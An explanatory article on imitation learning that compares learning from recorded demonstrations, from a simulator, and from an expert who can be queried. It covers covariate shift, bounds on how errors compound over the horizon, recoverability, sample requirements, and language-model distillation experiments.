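# Imitation learning from data alone, with a simulator, or with an expert who can be asked: safety, cost and realism

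## Learning from demonstrations and the three kinds of access

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, acquires a skill by copying an expert. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for it. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and game-playing programs.

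People usually use imitation learning when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, needs a reward function, a rule that scores what the learner does so that it can try things out and keep what scores well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function would need an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could specify the weights with any confidence, even though they could drive competently.

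The expert can be a person, a program or another model. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) trained a one-fifth-scale car on dirt tracks to copy a planning program. The program used satellite positioning and motion sensors that together cost more than $6,000, while the learner used only a camera and wheel-speed sensors costing less than $500. In language modelling, the expert is often a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns to reproduce. This is called distillation, and Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) count it as imitation learning in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish the two: at a crossroads, an imitator learns that the expert turned right, whereas a distilled model learns that the expert gave right a probability of 80% and left 20%.

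### A car, a track and a recorded driver

*A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) introduces the subject with the example of a car that learns to drive laps of a track. Engineers fit the car with cameras and sensors that measure the angle of the steering wheel and the pressure on the pedals. An expert then drives some laps while the cameras and sensors record.

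The car's *state* at each instant is its position, heading, speed and anything else that affects what happens next. The camera image is an imperfect substitute for the state because a single frame does not show how fast the car is going or how much grip it has. An *action* is what the driver or the car does in a state, here a wheel angle and a pedal pressure. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The driver has a policy, even though nobody could write it out, and the learner must find one that drives as well.

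A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, such as one lap. A *rollout* is one run of a policy in which its own actions determine what it observes next. Feeding the recorded video to a neural network and comparing its steering with the driver's is not a rollout, because the video follows the driver's path whatever the network outputs. The *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in one run. If a driving policy chooses an action ten times a second and a lap takes a minute, the horizon is 600. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the horizon is the length of the answer.

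A *Markov decision process* consists of the possible states and actions, a distribution over starting states, a horizon, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for any present state and action. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the present state and action. For example, if the car enters a bend at a given speed and angle, how it got there doesn't affect the chances of what happens next.

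Imitation learning keeps all of this, except that the learner never sees the reward. Some laps are still better than others, but the recorded trajectories are *reward-free*, meaning they contain only states and actions. If the learner is also allowed to drive, it observes where the car went but not whether that was good.

The hidden reward still defines success. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects on average in one run, and π_E for the expert's policy. The *imitation gap* is then

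J(π_E) − J(π),

the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. Suppose the reward is one point for every decision taken with all four wheels on the track. If the driver averages 600 points a lap and the learner 540, the imitation gap is 60. The learner cannot work this number out, but researchers can, on test tasks where they withhold the reward during training and use it only for marking.

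A gap of zero means that the learner does as well as the expert under that reward, though it may take a different line round the track. The gap is negative if the learner does better than the expert. A learner with a gap of zero can still be bad, since a perfect copy of a poor driver has a gap of zero. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that the expert in their analysis is an arbitrary policy and need not be optimal.

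### What the learner may do

How well the learner can close the gap depends heavily on what it is allowed to do besides learn from the recording. There are three main arrangements.

In the *data-only regime*, the learner has only the recorded laps. It can train on them any number of times, but the car does not drive itself until training is over.

In the *simulator regime*, the learner has the recorded laps and can also run its own policy. It steers, sees the next state and steers again, so it finds out which states its policy leads to. It receives no score, and nobody tells it what the driver would have done.

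In the *queryable-expert regime*, the learner runs its own policy and can ask the expert for an action in a state it has reached. In Swamy's version, the engineers record a lap the car drives itself, show the driver each image from it, and ask what the driver would have done there. This regime needs rollouts as much as the simulator regime does, because the driver's advice is valuable for the places where the learner's own driving takes the car, and only a rollout shows which places those are. Recorded laps by the expert are optional. Pan and colleagues began with data from their expert's runs, while Swamy's version starts with an empty dataset.

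| Regime | Recorded demonstrations | Environment for the learner's own runs | Expert who answers queries | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | offline, batch, no-interaction |
| Simulator | Needed | Needed | Not needed | online, known-transition, inverse reinforcement learning |
| Queryable-expert | Optional | Needed | Needed | interactive, active, online |

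Each kind of access also allows a different comparison between learner and expert, as Swamy points out. With the log alone, the engineers can compare the two only in states the driver reached, by looking at what each would do given an image from the driver's lap. With an environment, they can compare the car's whole laps with the driver's. With an expert they can query, they can compare actions in the states the car reached.

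In the simulator regime, the learner can also practise in the real world. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, require only an accurate simulator or the real world, so a learner that practises on the actual track is in the same regime as one that practises in software. Practice on the track removes the reality gap, the difference between a policy's behaviour in a simulator and in the world, but it brings back physical risk. Pan and colleagues, who ran their learner on the physical car, warned that one poor decision could damage it and require weeks of repairs. They gave a separate safety controller priority over both learner and expert to prevent high-speed crashes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, add that real attempts use up time, equipment and energy, and often need a person to supervise or to put things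 back afterwards.

A simulator can also usually start from any state, so engineers can place a simulated car halfway round a bend at full speed as often as they like. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of starting a humanoid robot in the middle of a backflip, which is hard to do with a real robot.

Some arrangements fall outside the table. An expert might say how much each possible action is worth instead of naming one, or the learner might see rewards as well as the expert's advice. Viano and colleagues treat both as separate problems, since each gives the learner information it lacks in all three regimes. Imitation from states alone also falls outside the table. For instance, a learner given video of a race with no record of the wheel or pedals has to infer what the driver did.

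### Where the division comes from, and what papers call it

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is one of two works that set out the three-way division in its present form. It distinguishes "no-interaction", "known-transition" and "active" settings to study what any learner could achieve in each. The active learner starts without a dataset but gets as many episodes with the expert as the no-interaction learner gets recorded trajectories. The known-transition learner is given the exact transition probabilities and the exact distribution of starting states, whereas a learner that can only run a simulator has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. A result proved for known transitions therefore does not automatically apply to a learner with an ordinary simulator.

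The following year Swamy and colleagues sorted imitation methods by what the learner tries to match, and found that the classes differed in whether they needed an environment and an expert the learner could query. They called the classes "off-Q", "reward" and "on-Q", after the mathematical quantities involved. The plainer labels "offline", "online" and "interactive" come from Swamy's post about the paper.

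Terminology still varies despite those labels. The most confusing term is "online imitation learning", which has two incompatible meanings. Swamy's post uses it for the simulator regime. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, likewise define it by access to the environment or an accurate simulator, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis mark methods as online when training involves direct interaction with the environment. For Pan and colleagues and for Foster and colleagues, however, it means that the learner can query the expert, as it does in *Explaining Fast Improvement in Online Imitation Learning* (2020). The confusion arises partly because many papers sort the three regimes into only two categories, offline and online. When Foster and colleagues ask whether online imitation learning really needs less data than offline,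 they are comparing a queryable expert with a fixed log, so their answer does not cover a learner that has a simulator but no expert to query.

The meaning of "interactive" has also begun to shift. Viano and colleagues reserve the word for learners that query the expert, as Swamy did in 2021. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, apply it to methods that need only the environment, and call an expert who answers queries "queryable". Swamy's 2026 thesis describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward from the demonstrations and then practises in the environment to maximise it, as a popular form of interactive imitation learning, although it involves no queries. With any paper, it is safest to ignore the label and check whether the method queries the expert about states the learner has reached.

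The word "regime" can also mislead. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes "three regimes of covariate shift": easy, Goldilocks and hard. These describe how hard the learner's problem is, not what access the learner has.

### Covariate shift

*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the demonstrations and the states that the learner reaches by its own actions. (In statistics, "covariates" are the inputs to a prediction.) This shift is the main reason the kind of access matters.

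Suppose the driver takes a certain bend on nearly the same line every lap. The log then holds hundreds of images from that line and almost none from a metre outside it. The learner copies the driver well but not perfectly, and one day it turns in slightly late and the car runs wide. The camera now shows more grass and less tarmac than in any image from the driver's laps, so the network's steering angle is close to a guess. A bad guess sends the car wider still, where the log has even fewer images. A more skilful driver does not fix this and may make it worse, because the more exactly the driver holds the line, the fewer examples there are of getting back to it.

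Ordinary prediction tasks do not have this problem. Mislabeling one photograph does not change which photograph comes next, so a program's error rate on held-out examples is a fair guide to its error rate in use. A driving policy's actions, however, affect its future inputs. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to stop at a yellow light and has its own previous action among its inputs. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is almost always still braking, so repeating the previous action predicts the driver's next action extremely well. On the road, once the car brakes by mistake, that input leads it to keep braking. Held-out recordings from the same driver would not have exposed the fault, because the previous action in them was always the driver's own.

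With only the log, the engineers cannot tell whether the car would recover from running wide, because neither the training data nor the test data contain that situation. With a simulator, the car runs wide during training, and the learner can detect that its laps no longer resemble the driver's, but it has to work out on its own how to return to the line. With a queryable expert, the driver supplies the missing steering angle for the image recorded when the car ran wide, though this is of limited use if the car has already crashed, for example by going off a cliff beside the track.

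## How small errors grow over a long task in each regime

Suppose a driving policy matches the driver's action on 99.99% of images from laps not used in training. Whether that is good enough depends on how long the car has to drive and what happens after a wrong action. It also depends on the regime, because each kind of access lets the learner measure, and so reduce, a different kind of error.

### The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning

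Behaviour cloning, the usual method in the data-only regime, is supervised learning of the expert's actions from recorded states. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its imitation gap can grow with the square of the horizon. The argument below assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that each decision earns a reward between 0 and 1.

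Let ε be the chance that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in a state the expert visits. Until its first error, the learner has acted as the expert would, so it is still in states the expert visits and ε still applies. The first error therefore falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), the chance of t − 1 right choices followed by a wrong one.

After that error, the car may be somewhere the driver never went. ε covers only the expert's states, so it doesn't measure what the learner will do there. In the worst case, the learner earns nothing from then on, so an error at step t loses the reward of T − t + 1 steps.

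The expected loss is the probability of each case times its cost, added up over the run:

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1), for t = 1 to T.

The sum has T terms, each at most εT, so the total is at most εT². A run also cannot lose more than T, so Rajaraman and colleagues, who gave this version of the argument in 2020, state the bound as the smaller of T and εT².

Take a horizon of 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, and an ε of 0.0001. About 9.5% of runs contain an error. If the car can never recover, it loses about 48 steps on average, against a bound of 100. If each error costs only 10 steps, the average loss is about 1 step. The difference widens as the task gets longer:

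| Horizon | Runs with an error | Average steps lost, no recovery | Bound εT² | Average steps lost, 10 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 48 | 100 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 18% | 187 | 400 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | about 3,680 | 10,000 | 10 |

Making a task ten times as long multiplies the average loss by ten if the car recovers from its errors, and by about 76 if it does not. Without recovery, the average loss on the shorter task is 48 steps, but nine runs in ten lose nothing and the others lose about 500 steps each.

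The bound is about twice the average loss because the first error tends to come near the middle of the run, while the bound is calculated as if every error lost all T steps. The bound has to allow for this because ε is an average over the whole run, and the errors may not be spread evenly. Consider a policy that goes wrong at the first step in 10% of runs and never goes wrong afterwards. Its average error rate is also 0.0001, yet it loses 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 steps, exactly the bound. Both policies would get the same score on held-out recordings.

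Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a 2006 example in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, with error rate ε. In use, the program must predict from its own previous output instead. With the figures above, their formula gives about 47 wrong items in a sequence of 1,000, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

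Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes the same problem in a kart-racing video game. A simple linear model learned to steer from screenshots, and its error on held-out data was close to its error on the training data, so it had not just memorised its examples. The kart still failed three or four times a lap, and more demonstrations never eliminated the failures. Bagnell also advises interpreting T as how long the effects of one mistake can last, rather than as the full length of the task. An hour's drive at ten decisions a second has 36,000 decisions, but if the effects of every mistake disappear within five seconds, the effective horizon is 50 decisions.

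The worked figures are based on the assumption that every step carries the same independent risk. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, describes this as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It reports that outcomes tend to be either fine or catastrophic, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers the catastrophic ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides some evidence that errors lead to more errors. It estimates that earlier errors contributed to later ones in roughly 20% of failed agent runs on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping tasks) and 48% on ALFWorld (text-based household tasks). These estimates are rough because deciding whether a step was correct is partly a matter of judgement.

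Errors can also grow faster than quadratically. The quadratic derivation treats each action as either matching the expert's or not. Steering angles and motor commands are continuous, so the learner is nearly always slightly off, and engineers measure by how much. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) constructs a case in which a policy keeps this error within a standard bound in training, yet the error can still grow as 2^T when the policy runs. The case applies to policies that choose each action from the present state alone.

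### Whose states and whose actions

For each regime, Swamy and colleagues wrote a formula for the imitation gap based on the comparison that regime allows, then derived a bound from it. Two of the three formulas use a Q-value, Q^π(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following policy π to the end of the run.

For the simulator regime, the formula is

J(π_E) − J(π) = total reward in the expert's runs − total reward in the learner's runs.

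The comparison goes step by step, and one step is worth at most 1.

For the data-only regime, it is

J(π_E) − J(π) = the sum, over states in the expert's runs, of Q^π(s, expert's action) − Q^π(s, learner's action).

The Q-value is the learner's because the learner keeps acting after a wrong action. If it hasn't learned to recover, that one action can ruin the rest of the run, up to T steps.

For the queryable-expert regime, it is

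J(π_E) − J(π) = the sum, over states in the learner's runs, of Q^E(s, expert's action) − Q^E(s, learner's action).

Q^E is the expert's Q-value, so this formula measures how much worse each wrong action makes the result if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The task's *recoverability*, μ, is the most that one action can worsen the result in that case.

All three equations are exact, but the learner cannot evaluate any of them because it has no access to the reward. Swamy and colleagues therefore set up a game in which an opponent searches a set of candidate functions for the one on which learner and expert differ most, and the learner adjusts its policy to reduce that difference. If the learner reduces the difference to ε per step, relative to the range of the functions in the set, the bound is ε times T steps times the most that a difference at one step can matter.

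| Regime | States in the comparison | Actions in the comparison | Most that one step can matter | Bound on the imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | Expert's | Learner's and expert's, in the same states | T | εT² |
| Simulator | Learner's on one side, expert's on the other | Each one's own | 1 | εT |
| Queryable-expert | Learner's | Learner's and expert's, in the same states | μ | εμT |

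The bounds leave out constant factors. Swamy and colleagues also constructed tasks in which the gap grows as εT² with data only and as εT with a simulator, so neither bound can be improved without further assumptions. Swamy and colleagues write H for recoverability, while Rajaraman and colleagues and many others use H for the horizon.

The εμT bound goes back to Ross and colleagues, whose proof can be illustrated with a car driving a series of laps. The expert drives the whole first lap. In each later lap, the learner drives first and hands the wheel to the expert one step later than in the lap before, until the learner drives all T steps. Two consecutive laps differ by one action of the learner's, after which the expert drives in both. That action is wrong with probability ε on average, and a wrong action adds at most μ to the total cost. There are T such changes between the first lap and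 the last, so together they add at most εμT.

In the table, ε is the difference that remains in each regime's own comparison, not the share of actions the learner gets wrong. The same policy can have a different ε in each regime, so although the simulator's bound is the lowest and does not depend on μ, this does not necessarily make a simulator the best option.

The policy that goes over the edge at the first step in 10% of runs, and otherwise drives perfectly, has the same bound on its loss with or without a simulator. In the expert's states it makes one error in 10,000 decisions, so ε is 0.0001 and the data-only bound is 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100. In a simulator, the learner spends a tenth of its time in states the expert never visits, so ε is 0.1 and the bound is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The measured error is a thousand times larger in the simulator, which makes the fault easier to detect but the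 policy no safer. With either measure, the learner must go over the edge in no more than one run in a thousand to bring the loss down to 1 step. Matching whole runs can also take far more computation than matching single actions.

### Recoverability, with a loop and a cliff

Recoverability is the largest value, over all states, actions and times, of

Q^E(s, expert's action) − Q^E(s, a).

If the expert needs at most ten steps to repair any single mistake, and each step is worth at most 1, then μ is at most 10. The bound for the earlier example is then 0.0001 × 10 × 1,000 = 1, which matches the last column of the first table. However, that column assumes that the learner does recover, and a low μ shows only that the expert could.

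Swamy and colleagues use two small tasks to separate these cases. In LOOP, the aim is to spend time in one good state. The learner can slip into another state that the demonstrations never include, but the expert would return from it in a single action, so μ is 1. In CLIFF, one wrong action puts the learner in a state it can never leave, so μ is as large as the horizon.

A cloned policy can do as badly in LOOP as in CLIFF. In LOOP, it has no example of what to do in the other state, so it may keep choosing wrongly until the run ends, even though it could return in one step. Practice in a simulator or a single query to the expert would let it find the way back.

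In CLIFF, neither a simulator nor an expert who can be asked helps the learner after it falls, because it cannot get back. Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this for a task in which the expert stays in one state and any departure is permanent. If the learner departs with probability κ at each step, the gap grows as κT², whatever the learner had access to in training. More access may make wrong actions rarer, but it cannot reduce the harm each one does. To keep the gap proportional to T, the learner's error rate has to shrink as the task gets longer, so that at a horizon of 10,000 it is a tenth of what it could be at 1,000.

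Between LOOP and CLIFF, the εμT bound ranges from effectively the simulator's bound, when μ is a small constant, to effectively the data-only bound, when μ is close to T. Whether μ is small depends on the expert as well as the task. An expert who has never driven on grass and freezes there has a high μ on a track where a rally driver would have a low one. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues leave open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty for a learner that cannot copy the expert exactly. The expert's recovery may need a manoeuvre that the learner cannot perform.

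Demonstrations alone can be enough for learning to recover from errors if the expert is slightly inconsistent. Spencer and colleagues consider an expert who at least occasionally visits every state the learner visits. If the learner is in no state more than C times as often as the expert, the gap of a cloned policy is at most the smaller of CμεT and εT². With the earlier figures, a μ of 10 and a C of 5, the bound falls from 100 to 5. With a C of 100, it is back at 100. If a driver always holds the same line, C is very large, or infinite if the learner reaches places the driver never does.

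### How many demonstrations each regime needs

The bounds so far take ε as given, but in practice it depends on how much data the learner has. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out this relationship for *tabular* tasks, which have a finite list of states and where the right action in one state gives no hint about the right action in another. Their worst case also allows the expert to follow a different rule at every time step. Below, |S| is the number of states, N is the number of demonstrations, and the expert is again assumed to be deterministic.

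A cloned policy copies the expert in every state that the log contains for that time step, so it can only go wrong in states that the log misses. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the average chance of meeting such a state at any one step is at most about |S|/N. With this in place of ε, the quadratic bound becomes

|S|T²/N.

They also prove that no other method using only the log can do better in the worst case. This is stronger than the earlier examples of quadratic growth, which showed only that a policy with error rate ε *can* do that badly. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a single demonstration would be enough to learn the task perfectly.

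The same limit applies to a learner that can query the expert during N runs of its own. The proof uses a task much like CLIFF. In every state except one, the expert's action leads to a randomly drawn state, and every other action leads to a dead end with no reward and no exit. A learner that departs from the expert's advice lands in the dead end and learns nothing more in that run. Its most informative option is to ask for the expert's action at every step and follow it. This produces the same data as a recorded demonstration, so N runs with queries give it no more information than N demonstrations.

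Knowledge of the dynamics, meaning the exact probabilities of each next state, does help. For this case Rajaraman and colleagues give a method whose gap is at most of the order of

min{|S|T^(3/2)/N, T√(|S|/N)}.

The method copies the expert wherever the log records the expert's action. Elsewhere, it chooses actions so that the learner's runs resemble a second, held-out set of demonstrations. The first term is the smaller one when the number of demonstrations, N, exceeds |S|T, which is 50,000 for 50 states and a horizon of 1,000. With that many demonstrations, ignoring constants, the data-only limit is 1,000 steps, the entire run, while the limit with known dynamics is about 32. For an expert who chooses at random between actions, the bound with known dynamics is no better than the one for the log alone.

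Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, explain where the improvement comes from. If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, its chance of having made a mistake by step t grows to about |S|t/N, and summing this over T steps gives |S|T²/N. To do better, the learner has to recover from earlier mistakes, and it cannot plan a recovery without knowing where its actions lead. Knowing the dynamics can also prevent mistakes. In the task with the dead end, a learner that knows them can identify the one action in each state that does not lead there.

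The same paper proves that growth of T^(3/2) is the best possible in general once a task has three or more states. It also shows that knowing the expert is optimal can help. In the four-state task behind the paper's lower bound, this knowledge reduces the growth from T^(3/2) to T. When the learner has only the log, it makes no difference in the worst case.

The result about queries seemed at odds with practice, where learners that query an expert often beat cloned ones. A follow-up, by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, traced the conflict to the dead end, from which even the expert could not return. Experts in most practical tasks, such as driving, can usually recover from a local mistake. If the task has recoverability μ, a learner with queries can achieve a gap of about

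μ|S|T/N,

and the log alone still leaves |S|T²/N in the worst case. To prove the second part, they gave the dead end a single exit. One action leads out, hidden among at least T possible actions, and the demonstrations never show it because the expert never goes there. A queryable expert reveals the exit the first time the learner asks. Without one, the learner can only guess, and with so many actions it will probably not find the exit before the run ends.

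Under these limits, if a task becomes ten times as long, engineers need about 100 times as many demonstrations to keep the total gap the same with the log alone. With known dynamics they need about 32 times as many, provided they have enough for the first term to apply. With a queryable expert and a fixed μ, ten times as many runs are enough. These are worst cases for tasks in which nothing learned in one state applies to another, so they are a poor guide to how many demonstrations a neural network needs on a real track.

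Mistakes by the expert can widen the difference much further. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied an expert who follows a good policy but slips with a fixed probability at each step and does something else. The learner has to match the good policy without the slips. From recordings alone, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon once the expert slips more than roughly once per run. This is because recordings contain hardly any states from late in a clean run. If the expert slips on 1% of steps, only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps is free of slips. A learner that can query the expert can reach those states by running its own policy and ask about them. With queries, the number grows only as T², if the learner knows how often the expert slips and in what way.

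Some errors also remain however much data the learner has. A learner with only a camera may be unable to copy an expert who used satellite positioning, and then ε has a floor above zero. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) measured how the gap grows in tasks where the learner sees less than its expert. The gap for cloned policies rose strongly with the length of the task, even after adjusting for that length and for the learner's error in predicting actions. The rise was weaker for policies trained with DAgger, the best-known method for learning from an expert who can be asked. Foster and colleagues, by contrast, found little growth when they used a logarithmic loss to clone experts that the learner could represent. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that a learner's inability to represent its expert may be a more basic cause of compounding error than a shortage of demonstrations.

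## When demonstrations alone are enough

The quadratic bound gives the worst case for a cloned policy at a given error rate, and a learner with plenty of recordings may do better. Several teams have revisited this question since 2024, and their results depend mostly on whether the learner's model can represent the expert's policy.

An expert is *realizable* if some setting of the learner's model reproduces the expert's policy exactly; otherwise the problem is *misspecified*. The expert is realizable when a network copies another of the same design, but usually not when a small network copies a large one, and not for the earlier car that had only a camera. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call the resulting shortfall misspecification error. A better algorithm or more computation cannot remove this error, because it depends only on the expert and the policies available to the learner.

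### Where the quadratic argument was loose

Foster and colleagues studied behaviour cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which is also the usual loss for training language models. For each recorded decision, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner's policy gives to the expert's action. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The losses over a run add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner would make all of the expert's choices, so minimising the total fits the policy to whole runs, not just separate decisions.

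For a deterministic, realizable expert, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

Here N is the number of demonstrations, R is the most reward that one run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, a simple measure of the model's complexity. The horizon, T, does not appear in the bound, so if the only reward is one point for reaching the finish, R is 1 and the length of the task makes no difference. If every decision can earn a point, R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

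Suppose a learner chooses among a million policies using 10,000 demonstrations of 1,000 decisions each, with δ = 0.05. The new bound is about 14 steps. The older argument, leaving out its constant factors, gives a bound of about 1,700 steps, which is uninformative because the run is only 1,000 steps long.

In the older argument, N demonstrations limit the learner's average error rate per decision to about log|Π|/N, and the imitation gap is at most R × T times that rate. Each of these bounds is tight for some task, but the tasks are different.

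The earlier policy that goes wrong at the first step in 10% of runs loses a lot for a policy with an error rate of 0.0001, but a hundred demonstrations would almost certainly expose it, since the chance that none of them contradicts it is about 0.003%. Another policy with the same error rate might be wrong at every decision in one run out of 10,000 and perfect in the rest. It would probably go undetected, but it loses at most 0.1 steps on average. The older argument combines an error rate that is hard to detect with a pattern of errors that demonstrations would easily reveal.

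Foster and colleagues avoid this by counting runs that contain any disagreement. Learner and expert are in the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The expert's recorded runs therefore give a fair estimate of what fraction of the learner's own runs will contain a disagreement. A run with no disagreement gets the same reward the expert would have got, and any other run gets at most R less. The cloned policy may still be unable to recover from a mistake, but with enough data mistakes become rare enough that this doesn't matter much.

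The result also depends on the policy sharing its parameters across time steps, as nearly all neural-network policies do. If the learner must learn a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the quadratic growth returns. The tabular limits of Rajaraman and colleagues, under which queries can help, apply to that case, so the two results do not conflict.

With shared parameters, queries do not help in the worst case. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and two possible experts in which every method has a gap of at least a constant times T/N. This holds even if the learner can query the expert, knows the dynamics and can recover from any mistake while losing only one step.

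A worst-case result doesn't rule out that queries help on particular tasks. In one example, the learner can tell which of two experts it is copying by visiting a certain state. The expert never goes there, so the recordings don't include that state, but a learner that deliberately visits it identifies the expert after a handful of runs. DAgger gains nothing in this example because it doesn't explore deliberately.

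Experts who choose at random between actions are harder to copy. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap again grows as T², even for learners that can query the expert. The slipping expert that Sriraman and colleagues studied is a different case, because the learner should not copy the slips.

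### Experiments with longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. Both tasks can run for any length without becoming more complicated. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning that always took their top-ranked action. The learners started from random weights but had the same architecture as the experts, which made the experts realizable. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 and rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's average the same.

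In Walker2d, the gap was about the same at every horizon. In BeamRider, it shrank slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples. Because the rewards were rescaled, a constant gap means the learner lost a constant share of the expert's reward. On a task that gives reward at every step, the unscaled reward lost would still rise in proportion to the horizon T.

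In two other tasks, the gap grew with the horizon. One required a language model to close a string of brackets in the right order. The other was a simple driving game with obstacles, where the gap grew only slightly. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the task gets longer. They show that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights rose strongly for the brackets and only a little for the driving game. So a long task can still need more demonstrations if it requires a more complex policy.

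By design, all four experiments satisfy the theorem's main assumption, that the learner can represent the expert. They show that cloning works over long horizons when this assumption holds, but they don't show how often it holds when a robot copies a person.

### Experts that a language model cannot copy

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared realizable and non-realizable experts for language models in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* To make a realizable expert, they improved a small model with reinforcement learning, then trained the original version to imitate the improved one. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on the expert's answers, with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the expert assigns probabilities to them.

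The experiments used models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on three tasks: Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 harder ones. Supervised fine-tuning matched the expert on all three. On-policy distillation did not improve accuracy or speed up learning.

The results were much worse with experts from outside the model family. The Countdown student trained on ready-made correct solutions, and the GSM8K student trained on answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that gets more than 95% of the problems right. Both students fell well short of their experts. The Countdown student also did much worse on puzzles with larger numbers than it had trained on. The GSM8K student lost more than two points on a general knowledge test, compared with at most half a point after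 training on the realizable expert.

The evidence that cloning fails with such experts is stronger than the evidence that queries would fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues did not run on-policy distillation with the outside experts on these tasks, and they rely on earlier studies to show that it has an advantage when the expert is much larger. The outside answers also differed in style from the student's, and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning probably left the realizable expert close to the model it started from. The experiment therefore cannot fully distinguish an expert the student cannot copy from one that is merely unfamiliar.

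Zhang and colleagues prove that the failure can happen with a single decision, so compounding errors are not needed to explain it. They treat a complete answer as one action, so T is 1. Suppose the expert solves a certain kind of problem by a shortcut in 99 answers out of 100, and by a longer method in the other. Both methods are correct, but the student can only use the longer one. It could get full marks that way, but it has to see an example of the longer method first. After 100 recorded answers to problems of that kind, there is still a 37% chance that it has seen none.

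In general, let C be the largest ratio between the probability that the best available student policy gives to an answer and the probability that the expert gives to it. In the example C is 100, and for a realizable expert it is 1. On the hardest tasks, any data-only method has a gap of at least the order of

min{1, C · log|Π| / N},

where rewards lie between 0 and 1. More demonstrations do help, but the student needs about C times as many.

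On-policy distillation can find the longer method faster because the expert scores the student's own answers. When the student tries the longer method, the expert assigns that answer a probability of 1% and a wrong alternative 0%. If the expert only supplied solutions, it would give the shortcut 99 times out of 100, just as in the recordings. The student must be able to produce the longer method occasionally without help, or there is nothing useful to score.

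Even then, the expert's scores can mislead. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem like throwing darts. A throw scores if it lands above a horizontal line, and the expert aims two units above the line and two units to the left of centre. One student can aim at any height but only along the vertical through the centre. Its closest match to the expert's aim is two units above the line, which scores 97.7% of the time. Another student can aim only along a diagonal from lower left to upper right. Its closest match is a point on the horizontal line, which scores 50% of the time, although aiming further up the diagonal would score far more often. Neither student can copy the expert, but the first differs only in its sideways aim, which doesn't affect the score.

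The choice of expert made a similar difference in a test on AIME, a mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues separately distilled two 7-billion-parameter experts into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, which initially scored 25.0%. One expert raised the student's score to 32.8%, the other only to 27.1%.

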